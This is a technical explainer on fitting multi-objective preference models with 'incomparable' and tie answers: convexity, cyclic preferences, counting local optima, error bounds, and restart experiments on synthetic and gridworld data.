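This is Davidson's tie model with a different name for the third answer. The model nominally has several objectives, but it uses only their sum S, which is all it can learn about them. It therefore gives "incomparable" the same probability at (0, 0) as at (8, −8). "Incomparable" is the most likely answer where |S| < α. This strip includes both identical options and extreme conflicts.

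Bianconi tested how much this matters on synthetic data. He generated 5,000 pairs described by three features, with a linear reward for each of two objectives. He labelled the pairs using Model A, Model B or Model C, and fitted all three models to each dataset. Model A uses the length of the conflict component as the score for "incomparable". Model B gives each combination of signs its own linear score. With two objectives, its probability of "incomparable" is proportional to e^(δ₁ − δ₂) + e^(δ₂ − δ₁), which also grows in both directions of conflict.

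He measured the fit by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the true answer probabilities P and the fitted ones Q. If M = (P + Q)/2 is their average, the divergence is

½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M),

where the sums run over the possible answers. It is 0 if P and Q are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, if they never give positive probability to the same answer. With natural logarithms, 50:50 against 60:40 gives about 0.005, 50:50 against 75:25 gives 0.034, and 50:50 against 90:10 gives 0.10. Bianconi reports the average divergence for each combination:

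| Fitted model | Labels from Model A | Labels from Model B | Labels from Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0048 | 0.0072 | 0.0332 |
| Model B | 0.0082 | 0.0043 | 0.0303 |
| Model C | 0.0792 | 0.1347 | 0.0032 |

Models A and B fit each other's data almost as well as their own, so the exact formula for conflict matters little here. Model C fits its own data well, but on A's or B's data it does at least ten times worse than those two models. Bianconi left Model C out of his later experiments.

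Part of that gap is unavoidable because Model C gives "indifferent" a probability of zero, while Models A and B sometimes produce that answer. The test does not separate this effect from that of the missing conflict term.

Models A and B also do poorly on data from Model C. One likely reason is that neither has an adjustable baseline score for "incomparable". When the objectives agree exactly, Model A's score for "incomparable" is always 0, whereas Model C can set it to any α. MOBT has such a baseline in its constant β. The losses of Models A and B are also non-convex, so a poor local optimum could have contributed.

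### Asking about each objective separately

Another approach preserves conflicts between objectives by asking the judge about each one separately, such as which route is faster and which is safer. Each objective gets its own Bradley-Terry model, and the total loss is the sum of the models' losses. This sum is convex because each term is convex in its own utility difference. Two routes, A and B, are incomparable when the fitted models put A ahead on one objective and B ahead on another.

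This works because the labels show which side of the ridge a pair belongs on, which the label "incomparable" does not. If the driver says that A is faster and B is safer, the loss is log(1 + e^(−δ₁)) + log(1 + e^(δ₂)). This loss is 0.04 at (4, −4), 1.39 at (0, 0) and 8.04 at (−4, 4), so only one valley remains.

Drago and colleagues list several projects that collect such labels, including one that asks for separate preferences on helpfulness and harmlessness. In a related approach, the judge receives a weight for each objective and gives a preference under those weights. If the judge prefers A with probability σ(w·δ) for known weights w, the loss is again convex in δ. Drago and colleagues object that this gives the judge the extra work of putting numbers on the objectives before combining them.

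Asking about each objective separately requires someone to name the objectives in advance. Bianconi (2025) points out that the designer may not know all of them, and that experts can often do a task without being able to explain their reasoning. A judge may know that two essays are good in different ways but be unable to say which ways. Separate labels also leave out how she would trade off the objectives, which an overall preference partly reveals.

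### Preferences that go round in a circle

Cyclic preferences rule out a convex loss too, even if the judge always picks a winner. A judge with three objectives can produce a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors by choosing whichever option is better on two of them. With utilities A = (3, 2, 1), B = (1, 3, 2) and C = (2, 1, 3), B beats A, C beats B and A beats C.

Neither Bradley-Terry nor the tie models can represent such a cycle. Fang and colleagues note that they all satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two rates, with a tie counted as half a win for each side.

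Suppose a model gives each option a vector of parameters, and f(a, b) is the probability that the option with parameters a beats the one with parameters b. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) prove that if −log f is jointly convex in a and b, the model cannot produce a cycle, in which one option usually beats a second, the second usually beats a third, and the third usually beats the first.

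To see why, suppose f(a, b), f(b, c) and f(c, a) are all above ½, so each of the three losses is below log 2. The three pairs of vectors average to (m, m), where m = (a + b + c)/3, because each of a, b and c appears once in first place and once in second. By convexity, the loss at (m, m) is at most the average of the three losses, so it is also below log 2. But (m, m) compares two identical options, so the probability must be ½ and the loss exactly log 2, which is a contradiction.

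Makhijani and Ugander's own proof takes more steps and assumes that shifting or rescaling all the parameters leaves the probabilities unchanged. Bradley-Terry does not satisfy the rescaling condition, because doubling every utility changes σ(δ). The argument above needs neither condition and works for cycles of any length.

Models that allow cycles therefore have a non-convex loss. In one version of the Blade-Chest model, for example, each player has an attack vector (the blade) and a defence vector (the chest), and the odds depend on products of one player's blade and the other's chest. Makhijani and Ugander's alternative, a noisy majority vote over several attributes, is non-convex for the same reason.

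A preference model can avoid the theorem by giving every pair of options its own probability, because its parameters then belong to pairs rather than to individual options. The maximum-likelihood estimate for each pair is the share of their comparisons that one option won. But the model needs 45 parameters for ten options, while Bradley-Terry needs nine. It also cannot predict the result for two options that nobody has compared, unless the modeller adds assumptions that link the pairs.

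### When the non-convexity comes from saving parameters

Recommendation systems involve a similar trade-off when they model many users. Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, put the utility of every item to every user in a table and apply Bradley-Terry to each user's comparisons. The loss is convex in the table's entries. But if the entries are unconstrained, one user's comparisons don't help estimate another's tastes.

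The usual remedy is to describe each user and each item by a few hidden features and compute the utility as the inner product of the user's features and the item's. The table then has low rank, meaning every row is a weighted sum of the same few patterns. The inner product makes the problem non-convex in the features, for the same reason as the product a·b in the earlier neural network example. Restricting the table's rank directly also leaves the problem non-convex, because the average of two rank-one tables can have rank two.

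Negahban and colleagues replace the rank with the nuclear norm, a convex function equal to the sum of the table's singular values. They prove that no other method can reduce the worst-case error by more than a logarithmic factor, so the convex substitute loses little accuracy here.

### Where the cases meet and part

The proofs about cycles and incomparable pairs both average situations that a model must tell apart. The three comparisons in a cycle average to a comparison between equals, where the model can't favour either side. Two opposite conflicts also average to equality, where a tie must be the most likely answer. In both cases, the difficulty comes from what the model has to predict about the judge. In low-rank models, each user's answers still follow Bradley-Terry, and the difficulty comes from describing the utilities compactly.

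Incomparable pairs and cyclic preferences can each occur without the other. MOBT represents incomparable pairs, but it cannot produce a cycle of clear preferences, because the odds of "better" against "worse" always favor the item with the higher total utility. Blade-Chest produces cycles but has no "incomparable" outcome. A judge with several objectives might show both behaviors, and a model that covered both would have both sources of non-convexity.

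Among the convex models here, only those fitted to separate answers about each objective recover what the conflict was about, and they require collecting more information. If an existing dataset records conflict only with the label "incomparable", dropping those pairs is the safer way to estimate total utility, provided the judge roughly follows Luce's axiom. Learning the separate objectives from those labels requires a non-convex fit, which can start from the convex estimate of total utility.

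## Where the local optima lie and how bad they can be

When the driver calls two routes incomparable, she does not say which is better on which objective. Fitting the model requires guessing this for every incomparable pair, and a single set of weights must produce all the guesses. With two objectives, every local optimum corresponds to one such set of guesses, so we can count the candidates and see how an optimum can be bad.

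### A lower edge of many bowls

Suppose utilities are linear, and let x be the features of option A minus those of option B. If w₁ and w₂ are the weight vectors for the two objectives, the utility differences are w₁·x and w₂·x. Let z = w₁ − w₂. The conflict component then has length |z·x|/√2, and the sign of z·x shows which objective is more favourable to A.

With γ fixed, Drago and colleagues split the MOBT loss of a whole dataset into two parts:

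total loss = C − (γ/√2) Σ |z·x|,

where the sum runs over the incomparable pairs only. C contains everything else and is convex in the parameters, while the second part is concave.

The absolute value |z·x| is the larger of z·x and −z·x. Choose a sign s, +1 or −1, for each incomparable pair, and replace |z·x| by s(z·x). This gives a new function for each pattern of signs:

L_s = C − (γ/√2) Σ s(z·x).

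The new term is linear, so every L_s is convex. A sign pattern is a set of guesses, one for each pair, about which objective favours which option. Where every guess is right, L_s equals the true loss, and each wrong guess adds √2·γ|z·x| to it. So the true loss at any point is the lowest of all the L_s there, like the lower edge of many overlapping bowls.

Every local optimum of the true loss is the lowest point of one of these bowls. At any local optimum, the bowl L_s of some pattern s touches the true loss. At nearby points, L_s is at least as high as the true loss, which is at least as high as it is at the optimum. The point is therefore also a local optimum of L_s, and because L_s is convex, it is a global one. So all local optima that come from the same pattern have the same loss.

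A bowl's lowest point is not always a local optimum. The bowl's guess may be wrong there, in which case another bowl lies beneath it and gradient descent passes through the point without stopping.

### Counting the consistent guesses

With m incomparable pairs there are 2^m sign patterns, but most of them are usually impossible. For example, if z·x is positive for two pairs with feature differences (1, 0) and (0, 1), it must also be positive for a third pair with difference (1, 1). Only patterns that some z can produce matter, because the lowest bowl at any z is the one for the pattern that z produces.

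Geometrically, each pair cuts the space of possible z with the hyperplane z·x = 0, and each consistent pattern is one of the regions between the cuts. Thomas Cover counted such regions in 1965. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces his computation, which adds one item at a time. Let N(m, k) be the number of regions for m pairs and k features. A new hyperplane splits every region it passes through and leaves the others whole. The old hyperplanes cut the new one into N(m, k − 1) pieces, one for each region it splits, so

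N(m + 1, k) = N(m, k) + N(m, k − 1).

One pair gives two regions, and from there the recursion leads to

N(m, k) = 2 [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, k − 1)],

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. Three pairs with two features give 2(1 + 2) = 6 patterns out of 8. A hundred pairs with two features give only 200 patterns out of about 10³⁰. With five features, the same hundred pairs give 7,852,352.

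This is the exact count if the feature differences are in general position, which here means that any k of them are linearly independent. Otherwise there are fewer regions, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that the exact number is harder to find. If ten judges all call the same pair incomparable, they add only one hyperplane in total.

Swapping the two objectives reverses every sign, so the patterns come in equivalent pairs, and the local optima can have at most N(m, k)/2 different losses. For a fixed number of features, this bound grows like a power of m, which is why an exact search is possible. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) notes that Cover's formula counts the partitions but gives no way to list them, so such a search needs a separate method to find the patterns.

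There can be far more patterns than optima, because many bowls have their lowest point outside the region where their pattern applies. The earlier example, in which one judge in ten answers "incomparable", has two patterns but only one optimum, at equality, where the two bowls meet.

### A trap made of three pairs

Three pairs are enough to produce a bad local optimum. Suppose the driver compares each of three routes with the same ordinary road. The first adds a stretch of motorway, the second adds a detour through quiet lanes, and the third adds both. The feature differences are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). She calls the first two pairs incomparable and the third a tie.

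A sensible reading is that the motorway gains speed and loses safety while the lanes do the reverse, so z₁ and z₂ have opposite signs and the two effects cancel out. The other reading is that both additions trade speed for safety in the same direction. This fits the first two labels equally well but not the third, because the two conflicts would then add together instead of cancelling.

Let α = 1, β = 0 and γ = ½, as before. The driver never states a preference, so the best total utility difference is zero for every pair, leaving only z = (z₁, z₂) to fit. Let K = 2 + e ≈ 4.72 and q = e^(|z·x|/(2√2)). The loss on an incomparable pair is log(1 + K/q), and the loss on a tie is log(K + q) − 1.

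| z | Loss on the two incomparable pairs | Loss on the tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3.49 | 0.74 | 4.23 |
| (2.93, 2.93) | 1.97 | 1.54 | 3.51 |
| (8, 8) | 0.49 | 4.67 | 5.17 |
| (2.93, −2.93) | 1.97 | 0.74 | 2.71 |
| (8, −8) | 0.49 | 0.74 | 1.24 |

Along z = (a, −a), the tie keeps its loss of 0.74 and the other two losses fall towards zero, so the total approaches 0.74 without reaching it. Along z = (a, a), the loss on the tie grows. If y = e^(a/(2√2)), the slope in this direction is zero when

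K/(K + y) = y²/(K + y²).

Multiplying out gives y³ = K², so y is 2.81 and a is 2.93. The loss is strictly convex wherever z₁ and z₂ are both positive, and it is symmetric in the two, so this point is the only local minimum in that quadrant.

The model fits poorly at this optimum. It gives each "incomparable" label a probability of 37%. For the third pair, which the driver called a tie, it gives "incomparable" a probability of 63%. A model that gave every answer a probability of 25% would have a total loss of 4.16, so this optimum is not much better than guessing.

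A path out of the quadrant has to cross the line z₁ = 0 or z₂ = 0. The lowest crossing is at (0, 4.39) or its mirror image, where the loss is 3.68. The trap is only about 0.18 deep, but that is enough to hold gradient descent with small steps.

### Why half the starts fall in

Near z = (0, 0), the two incomparable labels push z₁ and z₂ away from zero, whatever their signs. If both are positive, the tie label pushes them back with less than a quarter of the force (the ratio is K to one). The initial signs therefore persist, and training settles on the reading it started with. If small starting weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, z₁ and z₂ have the same sign half the time, so half of all runs end at a loss of 3.51.

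This depends on the starting values being small. At (0.1, 12), the model fits the tie label so badly that the label pushes z₁ below zero, and a run started there ends on the good side. The share of runs that fail therefore depends on the data and on how the starting points are drawn.

Letting α and β vary within MOBT's limits, α > 0 ≥ β, instead of fixing them barely helps. The poor optimum is still there, now at α = 1.15 with a lower loss of 3.50, while the loss on the good side can now fall to zero.

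The trap disappears if five judges, instead of one, call the third pair a tie. Because five is more than K, their combined push exceeds that of an "incomparable" label everywhere in the quadrant. The loss then has no local minimum where both entries are positive, and descent leaves that quadrant from almost any start in it. There are still four sign patterns, but two of them no longer contain a local optimum.

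Collecting more of the same answers does not have this effect. If a hundred drivers each gave the original three answers, every loss would be a hundred times larger, but the local optimum would be in the same place.

### Copies that fit equally well

The example has a second poor optimum at (−2.93, −2.93) and a second good valley along (−a, a), which are copies of the first optimum and valley with the objectives swapped. Repeated fits would give four kinds of result but only two levels of loss, so counting distinct parameter vectors overstates the problem of local optima.

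Theorem 3.5 of Drago and colleagues describes all the copies. It assumes that utilities are linear, that the judge has seen varied enough pairs, with at least k(k + 1)/2 different feature differences, and that one further condition holds, which separates β from the effect of conflict. Two parameter settings with the same γ then give identical predictions if and only if they share the same α and β and their utilities are related by an orthogonal transformation that preserves the total utility. With two objectives, the only such transformations are leaving the utilities unchanged and swapping the objectives.

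With three or more objectives, there is a continuum of equivalent optima. MOBT uses only the sum of the utility differences and the length of the conflict component, and rotating the conflict component changes neither. For example, δ = (3, 0, 0) has an average of 1 and a conflict component of (2, −1, −1). Rotating that component by 180 degrees reverses it and gives δ = (−1, 2, 2). MOBT assigns both the same four probabilities, although option A is at least as good on every objective in the first case and worse on the first objective in the second. If the same rotation applies to every pair, no number of four-way answers can distinguish the original utilities from the rotated ones.

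Drago and colleagues give an example with two objectives on a grid of 25 cells, where a simulated judge compares paths by whether they reach a target cell and whether they stay in the top row. They fitted the model to 5,000 comparisons and averaged the results of ten runs, first putting each run's objectives in the same order so that the average would not mix them. The average reproduced the target objective almost exactly and showed the right pattern from row to row for the other objective, up to a constant.

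Copies agree on every predicted answer and on which behaviour has the highest total utility, but with three objectives they can still lead to different decisions. If a user instead chooses the behaviour that is best under some other weighting of the learned objectives, the result depends on the rotation. Another behaviour may then be better on all three true objectives at once, by up to a quarter of the widest range that any of them can take, a bound that Drago and colleagues prove cannot be improved in general. This does not happen with two objectives, because a swap only exchanges the names of the weights.

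So two runs with different parameters may fit equally well, but if their losses differ, the one with the higher loss has reached an inferior optimum. It is safest to compare the runs' predictions, since two fits with equal losses could still disagree about individual pairs.

### A third objective can open a way out

Counting sign patterns does not work for three objectives, because the conflict component then lies in a plane and can point in any direction within it. The concave part is therefore the minimum of infinitely many linear functions. Drago and colleagues have no finite list of candidates for this case.

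That does not make the optima worse. In the three-pair example, the first two pairs have conflict components c₁ and c₂, and the third has c₁ + c₂. With two objectives, c₂ can only point the same way as c₁ or the opposite way. To reverse direction, it must shrink to zero, which raises the loss on its "incomparable" label. With three objectives, c₂ can rotate without changing length. As it turns away from c₁, the sum c₁ + c₂ gets shorter, which lowers the loss on the third pair, the tie. The former local optimum is now a saddle point, and rotation alone lowers the total loss from 3.51 to 2.71.

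This is one small dataset, and larger ones may well have bad optima that no rotation can escape. But it is a reason not to assume that more objectives always mean more bad optima, since an extra dimension adds both directions in which the conflict can point and routes between them.

### What the error bounds promise

The example shows what can go wrong on chosen data. Drago and colleagues also bound the damage for data that a MOBT judge generates at random. They measure error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the judge's answer probabilities P to the fitted ones Q, which is

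Σ P log(P/Q),

summed over the four answers and averaged over the pairs shown. This is the same as the amount by which the fitted model's expected loss exceeds the true model's.

Let R limit the size of the parameters, let Λ limit the length of the feature differences, and let n be the number of comparisons. Theorem 3.3 covers the global optimum. With probability at least 1 − ε, and apart from constants and slowly growing factors, its error is at most

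RΛ d^(3/2) k √(log(1/ε)/n).

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this bound. If the judge does not follow MOBT, the bound also includes the smallest error any MOBT model could achieve.

Theorem 3.4 covers any local optimum of the fit with γ fixed at no less than its true value. Its bound has a term that shrinks at the same rate, plus another one:

2γRΛ√(dk) · P(∥).

Here γ is the judge's true conflict sensitivity, and P(∥) is the overall probability that she answers "incomparable". The second term does not contain n, so adding data does not change it.

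The reason lies in the concave part. At a local optimum, Drago and colleagues replace the concave part with a linear function that touches it there. The loss becomes convex, and the local optimum becomes its global minimum, so it beats the true parameters on this altered loss. On the real loss, the optimum can therefore be worse than the truth only by as much as the replacement overstates the true parameters' loss. For one incomparable pair, let c be the true conflict component and let v be the direction of the fitted one, with length 1. The overstatement is

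γ(‖c‖ − v·c).

It is zero if the fitted conflict points the same way as the true one, and 2γ‖c‖ if the two point in opposite directions. Theorem 3.4 assumes they are opposite for every incomparable pair and replaces ‖c‖ with its largest possible value.

With two objectives, the fitted conflict can point only the right way or the wrong way, apart from the case where it is zero. Remark E.1 uses this for a sharper result. A local optimum's average loss on the training data exceeds that of the true parameters by at most

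(√2·γ/n) Σ |z*·x|,

where z* is the true value of z and the sum runs only over those incomparable pairs for which the fit has the wrong sign or no sign at all. Pairs it has guessed correctly add nothing. Since the names of the objectives are arbitrary, the same bound holds with −z* in place of z*, and one can use whichever gives the smaller total.

### How loose the bounds are

We can check this with a variant of the three-pair example. In this variant, the driver follows MOBT with the same constants, her true weights are (4, −4) for speed and (−4, 4) for safety, and the three pairs come up equally often. Then z* = (8, −8). She answers "incomparable" 78% of the time on each of the first two pairs. On the third, she answers "tie" 48% of the time and "incomparable" 17% of the time.

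Even with unlimited data, the expected loss has a poor local optimum at about z = (2.75, 2.75). The model there gives "incomparable" a probability of 36% for each of the first two pairs and 60% for the third. As before, small starting points whose coordinates have the same sign lead to this optimum. Its average divergence from the driver's true probabilities is 0.37, compared with 0.47 for a model that gives each answer 25%.

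So an error that does not shrink with more data is a real possibility, and no refinement of the proof could remove the second term for local optima in general. Its size is another matter. With α and β held at their true values, the quantities compare as follows:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual error at the poor optimum | 0.37 |
| Bound from Remark E.1 | 1.47 |
| Extra term in Theorem 3.4, with R = 4 and Λ = √2 | 6.56 |

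Giving every answer a probability of 25% never produces an error above log 4 (1.39), so in this example neither bound guarantees that a local optimum is better than guessing. The sharper bound is four times too high for that, and the general one nearly eighteen times. The bounds are more informative when conflicts are weak or "incomparable" is a rare answer.

Both results are upper bounds, so they do not imply that a given dataset has a poor optimum. A large P(∥) is not evidence of one either. A dataset full of incomparable pairs can have a single optimum apart from its copies. With one feature, for example, z is a single number, so there are only two sign patterns, and swapping the objectives turns one into the other.

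P(∥) depends partly on which pairs the judge sees. Drago and colleagues bound it by the probability that the judge calls equal options "incomparable", plus a multiple of the average conflict in the pairs shown. A designer could tighten the guarantee by showing pairs with less conflict, but those pairs reveal less about how the objectives differ.

The theorems also assume that training has reached a local optimum. Drago and colleagues fitted their grid example with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, and note that it is not guaranteed to reach one. They therefore present the example as an illustration of the copies, not as a test of the bounds. A run that stops early can be worse than the optimum it was approaching, and the final loss alone does not show whether a run stopped early or reached an optimum.

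## How the spread of outcomes across random starts is measured

The error bounds limit how bad a local optimum can be, but not how often training ends at a bad one. That frequency depends on the data and the starting point, so researchers measure it by experiment. They fit the same model to the same data many times, from a new random start each time, and compare where the runs end.

### The restart experiment

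In a restart experiment, only the starting parameters change, while the recorded answers, the model's formula, the optimiser and its stopping rule stay the same. The researcher draws the starting parameters independently from some distribution, and the share of failed runs depends on that distribution, as in the example with three pairs.

The final training loss is the most direct evidence about local optima, because it is the quantity the optimiser is designed to reduce. The held-out loss, the average loss on answers kept out of the fitting, shows whether differences in training loss between starts matter for new answers. If the same routes appear in many pairs, it is better to hold out whole routes than single pairs, because holding out single pairs tests only how well the model handles new combinations of familiar routes.

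The researcher should also keep each run's predictions, because runs with equal losses can make different predictions. Suppose one run gives the recorded answers to two pairs probabilities of 90% and 40%, and another run gives them 40% and 90%. Both runs have a total loss of 1.02, but they disagree about each pair. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two runs' predictions, averaged over pairs, measures this disagreement. It is zero for equivalent copies.

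### Other sources of variation

A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws a program makes. Running a program with several seeds is easy, but one seed often controls several things at once. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning a language model, the seed set both the starting values of some trainable weights and the order of the training examples. The variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report as the error bar. This between-run variance is a good measure of how far to trust a difference between two training recipes, but it cannot be used to tell how much of the spread comes from the starting values.

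Drago and colleagues mixed even more sources of variation in their grid example. They collected new trajectories and new comparisons for each of ten seeded runs. Of the 5,000 comparisons, they used 1,000 as a test set and 800 to decide when to stop fitting, which left 3,200 for the fitting itself. The runs therefore differed in their data and stopping times as well as their starting weights. This design suits an experiment on how well the method recovers the rewards on average, but not one on local optima.

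| Source of variation | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Keep the data and their order, and draw new starting parameters |
| Data order | Keep the starting point, and reshuffle the training examples |
| Data sampling | Collect several datasets of the same size, and average over many starts on each |
| Unfinished optimisation | Let every run continue, and see whether its loss still falls |

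An optimiser that uses the whole dataset at every step removes the second source. With several datasets and many starts on each, the variance of the final loss splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a dataset + variance of the dataset averages.

Only the first part can come from the starting points.

Unfinished optimisation is the hardest source of spread to rule out, but it helps to fit a convex model to similar data with the same optimiser as a control. Every finished run of the convex model should have the same loss, so any spread measures the optimiser's imprecision.

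### What the summary statistics reveal

The mean final loss is the expected loss of a single run. The minimum is the loss a researcher gets by keeping the best run, and the global minimum can be no higher. Adding runs can only lower the minimum and raise the maximum, so two experiments' minimums and maximums are comparable only if the experiments have the same number of runs.

The standard deviation of the final losses combines how often runs fail with how badly they fail. If a fraction q of the runs end at a loss g higher than the loss shared by the rest, the standard deviation is g√(q(1 − q)). It is 24 if one run in ten ends 80 higher, and also if half the runs end 48 higher. A sorted list of the final losses would distinguish these cases.

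The spread can be small even when every run has missed the best optimum. If only 5% of starts lead to that optimum, ten runs will all miss it about 60% of the time, and they may agree closely on a worse one. With simulated data, the researcher can also compute the loss of the true parameters, and any run that ends above that loss has not found the global minimum.

Dividing the total loss by the number of pairs makes datasets of different sizes easier to compare, but it can make important differences look negligible. If one fit's total loss is 1 lower than another's, the recorded answers are e (about 2.7) times as probable under the first fit, however many pairs there are.

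### Ten runs on a gridworld

Bianconi ran a restart experiment on a grid of 25 cells. A simulated agent starts in the bottom-left corner and at each step moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. It has three objectives:

- The bottom-right cell gives a reward of 1, and every other cell gives −0.1.
- Each row below the top one costs another half point.
- Any cell touching one of the two obstacles, even diagonally, costs 1 point.

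He placed the obstacles and the goal so that these objectives would conflict.

An agent moving at random produced 300 trajectories. A simulated judge compared every pair, which gave 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 labelled pairs. The features of a trajectory were the number of visits to each cell, so each objective had 25 weights to learn.

Bianconi tested Models A and B, his two four-answer models. In each test, the judge who produced the labels followed the model Bianconi was fitting. He minimised the loss with L-BFGS, a method that uses recent slopes to estimate the loss's curvature, and repeated each fit from ten different starting points.

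He also fitted ordinary Bradley-Terry models to gridworld data, leaving out the incomparable pairs and counting ties as half a win for each side. These fits are convex, so they can serve as a control.

| Fit | Mean loss | Standard deviation | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, two objectives, judge A | 20,261.76 | 0.06 | 20,261.67 | 20,261.86 |
| Bradley-Terry, two objectives, judge B | 19,296.21 | 0.12 | 19,296.03 | 19,296.35 |
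| Bradley-Terry, three objectives, judge A | 2,730.01 | 0.04 | 2,729.98 | 2,730.12 |
| Bradley-Terry, three objectives, judge B | 3,522.94 | 0.02 | 3,522.91 | 3,522.97 |
| Model A, three objectives | 5,202.66 | 1.08 | 5,201.78 | 5,204.74 |
| Model B, three objectives | 13,277.83 | 23.96 | 13,264.60 | 13,345.03 |

The spreads are more informative than the mean losses, which can't be used to judge which model is better because the fits use different labels and the Bradley-Terry fits also leave out some pairs. Bianconi concludes from the last two rows that for "more realistic and substantial datasets" the loss has properties similar to a convex function's.

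### Is the loss almost convex?

The convex fits have only one minimum, so the spread in their losses shows how precisely L-BFGS finishes. The gap between their best and worst runs is at most 0.32. For Model A the gap is 2.96, about nine times as large, and for Model B it is 80.43, about 250 times as large.

For Model B, most of the spread comes from a single run. The ten losses average 13,277.83 and the worst is 13,345.03, so the other nine average 13,270.37, about 75 below the worst. Those nine exceed the minimum by only 52 in total, so none of them can be close to the worst run.

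The log-likelihoods of the best and worst runs differ by only about 0.6%, or 0.0018 per pair. The typical (geometric mean) probability of a recorded answer is 74.4% in the best run and 74.3% in the worst. But over the whole dataset, the best run makes the answers about 10³⁵ times as probable as the worst run does.

We can also compare the gap with the noise in the labels. By standard large-sample theory, the best fit should have a lower loss than the true weights, by about half the number of fitted parameters, because it adapts to chance patterns in the labels. Model B has at most 77 parameters here (75 weights and two constants), so the expected difference is at most about 38, with a standard deviation of about 6. The worst run's loss is at least 80 above the global minimum, so that run almost certainly fits the training data worse than the weights that generated the labels, and the search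 failed on it.

It is less certain whether this run reached a poor local optimum or stopped early. The convex controls suggest that L-BFGS normally finishes, but it can stall in flat regions or near saddle points of a non-convex loss. Restarting the optimiser from the run's final parameters, with a small random push, would help to show which happened.

The practical effect also depends on how the extra loss is distributed across pairs. Predictions could be slightly worse on every pair, or the extra loss could all come from 40 pairs on which the probability of the recorded answer fell by a factor of 7.4. Misjudging a single trajectory could produce the second pattern, because each trajectory appears in 299 pairs. Telling which pattern occurred requires the two runs' predictions.

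Model A's results support Bianconi's reading better. Its ten losses differ by less than 3, far below the 38 or so expected from label noise. Part of this spread may come from optimiser imprecision, since Model A's conflict term has a corner at zero and L-BFGS works best on smooth functions.

Bianconi noticed that Model A separated the three objectives less cleanly than Model B, and suggested that Model A's loss might be more irregular. The spread of the losses suggests the opposite. A more likely reason is that Model A, like MOBT, fits the data equally well with the three objectives or with rotated copies that blend them.

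If ten random starts all end at the same loss, their endpoints are equally good, but the loss function may still be far from convex. For example, the loss in the earlier case where one judge in ten answers "incomparable" is non-convex but has a single optimum.

Bianconi attributes the convex-like behaviour to the small number of incomparable pairs relative to other pairs. This is plausible, because only incomparable pairs make the loss non-convex. But he chose his design to produce "a considerable amount" of them, which is in some tension with this explanation. One could test it directly by gradually increasing their share and repeating the ten runs at each level.

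### How much ten runs can rule out

Suppose a researcher defines failure in advance, for example as a final loss more than 10 above the best known loss. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten runs, this chance falls to 5% at p = 0.26. Ten successes therefore rule out failure rates above about 26% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. This applies to Model A if the best of its runs is close to the global minimum.

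Model B failed in one of ten runs. At the same confidence level, its failure rate could be as high as 39%. It could also be below 1%, though a failure in ten runs would then be unlikely.

Ten runs are enough to detect a trap like the one in the three-pair example, which catches half of all starts. All ten would miss it only once in 1,024 experiments. If a trap catches one start in ten, ten runs would miss it 35% of the time. Ruling out failure rates above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a failure, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299. A linear model with 77 parameters should be quick enough to fit that many times.

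These limits apply only to the dataset and the distribution of starting points in the experiment. Ten more runs on the same 44,850 pairs would make the estimate for that dataset more precise, but would not show how often other datasets have traps.

### Smaller datasets and another optimiser

Bianconi also fitted Model B to subsets of the pairs. For these fits he reports how well the model predicted the judge's answers, averaged over repeated runs, but not the spread of the losses. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a given answer that are correct. Recall is the share of the pairs with that answer that the model predicts correctly. The F1 score combines the two, with 1 as a perfect score.

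| Labelled pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.819 | 0.366 | 0.314 |
| 1,000 | 0.827 | 0.327 | 0.280 |
| 2,000 | 0.856 | 0.582 | 0.609 |
| 5,000 | 0.863 | 0.650 | 0.676 |
| 44,850 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.904 |

Small datasets clearly give worse models, but these averages don't show why. With 500 answers and about 75 weights, even the global optimum may be far from the truth. Or the average could combine a few good runs with many failed ones. Comparing final training losses across runs would distinguish these explanations, because scarce data can make a model poor without making the losses differ. The F1 score is slightly lower with 1,000 pairs than with 500, which suggests that chance variation between runs or samples is at least as large as this difference.

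Bianconi also repeated the fits to both models with Adam, using batches of 128 pairs and 150 passes through the data. Training was about ten times faster, but the average F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.69 for Model A and from 0.90 to 0.76 for Model B. He attributes the drop to noisier convergence. If he is right, most of the spread across restarts with Adam at these settings would come from unfinished optimisation.

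### Variation between neural reward models

Comparing final losses is less useful for neural networks, because different runs often reach similar accuracy on held-out data and still disagree about individual cases. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examines sets of models that have similar accuracy but differ in random aspects of their training. Models within such a set gave conflicting predictions on up to about half of the individual cases. The share of cases with conflicting predictions cannot fall as models are added to the set, so two models picked at random would usually disagree less often.

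An average can also hide differences between kinds of input. *CaveBench* (2026) tests language models on physical reasoning problems that involve one to six events. Two runs of the same preference-training method, with the same data and initial model, both scored 57.2% overall, but they scored 57% and 55% on four-event problems. Two runs of a second method scored 35% and 41.5% on four-event problems, a difference of 13 answers out of 200, but had identical scores on six-event problems. These models were trained directly on preferences and are not reward models, and two seeds per method are too few to estimate a spread. Still, the differences show why a restart experiment should record predictions by type of input.

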